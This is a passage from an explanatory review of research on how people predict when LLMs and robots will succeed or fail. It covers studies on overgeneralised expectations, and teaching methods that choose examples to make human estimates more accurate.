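Vafa and colleagues also report that more capable LLMs can do worse than smaller ones when mistakes matter a lot, because people become overconfident about them. This conclusion relies on the program's estimates of what people would believe, not on people's own answers. The differences are also tiny. At the setting where mistakes matter most, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the much weaker Alpaca 0.392. The score there almost entirely measures how sceptical the simulated person is about questions the LLM gets wrong. For both LLMs, that person gives such questions a slightly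 better than 60% chance of a correct answer. All eight LLMs compared are now old, so the findings on how people generalise will probably matter for longer than the ranking.

An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), suggests one reason for these errors. People expected an AI program that was good at one thing to be good at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. That would be a sensible way to judge a person, but it works badly for a program with uneven abilities.

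People also have expectations about an LLM before they see any examples. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to predict GPT-4o's choices in problems about risk, patience and generosity, without teaching them from examples (*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*). Individuals' predictions correlated highly with what they would have chosen themselves. The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of such systems predicted better, which suggests that ordinary use may not correct these expectations.

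Teaching people about a system's strengths and weaknesses might help them predict when it will fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), 20 people said whether they would rely on an LLM for each of 20 questions, read descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them got better at anticipating its failures (p = 0.0009). There was no untaught group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The lesson also used written descriptions, so the study doesn't show what people would have learned from examples alone.

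The descriptions didn't always help. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. Most of the figures for separate subjects must come from a single question. A rule about where a system fails is of little use to someone who can't tell which cases it covers. A passenger who knows that a car "struggles with merging" could have the same problem when deciding whether a particular slip road counts.

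People in these experiments only had to predict whether an LLM's answer would be right, which is easier than predicting which way a robot will go, as a pedestrian must. But predicting an LLM is harder in another way, because nothing like w* connects a question about football with one about chemistry. The program in Vafa and colleagues' study also looked for examples that would change people's estimates, rather than examples that would teach them, and the football puzzle shows that such a change can make the estimates worse.

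### A learner model without a reward

The program that predicts these changes is a different kind of learner model, based on how people respond to examples rather than on a theory of how they infer rewards. If it could also predict the direction and size of each change, a teacher could use it to look for examples that make people's expectations more accurate.

Suppose someone thinks an LLM has a 60% chance of correctly answering a question that it will get wrong. Seeing one example of the LLM's behaviour would raise their estimate to 85%, and seeing another would lower it to 45%. The first example would change the estimate more, but a teacher should pick the second because it would make the estimate more accurate. In practice, the teacher would add up the effects over many questions, since an example that improves one estimate may make another worse.

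Researchers could collect the same kind of data for a robot by asking people what it will do in one situation, showing them a clip of it in another, and then asking the same question again. This would take a lot of data, and Vafa and colleagues measured the effect of only one example at a time. They suggest that, under certain assumptions, the combined effect of several examples might be calculated from their individual effects, but they haven't tested this.

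Huang and colleagues similarly suggest working out what people wrongly conclude from the critical states they have seen, then showing them further states, critical or not, to correct those conclusions. If people who had watched a car handle ten emergencies expected it to brake at every bend, the best next clip might show it driving round an ordinary bend without braking.
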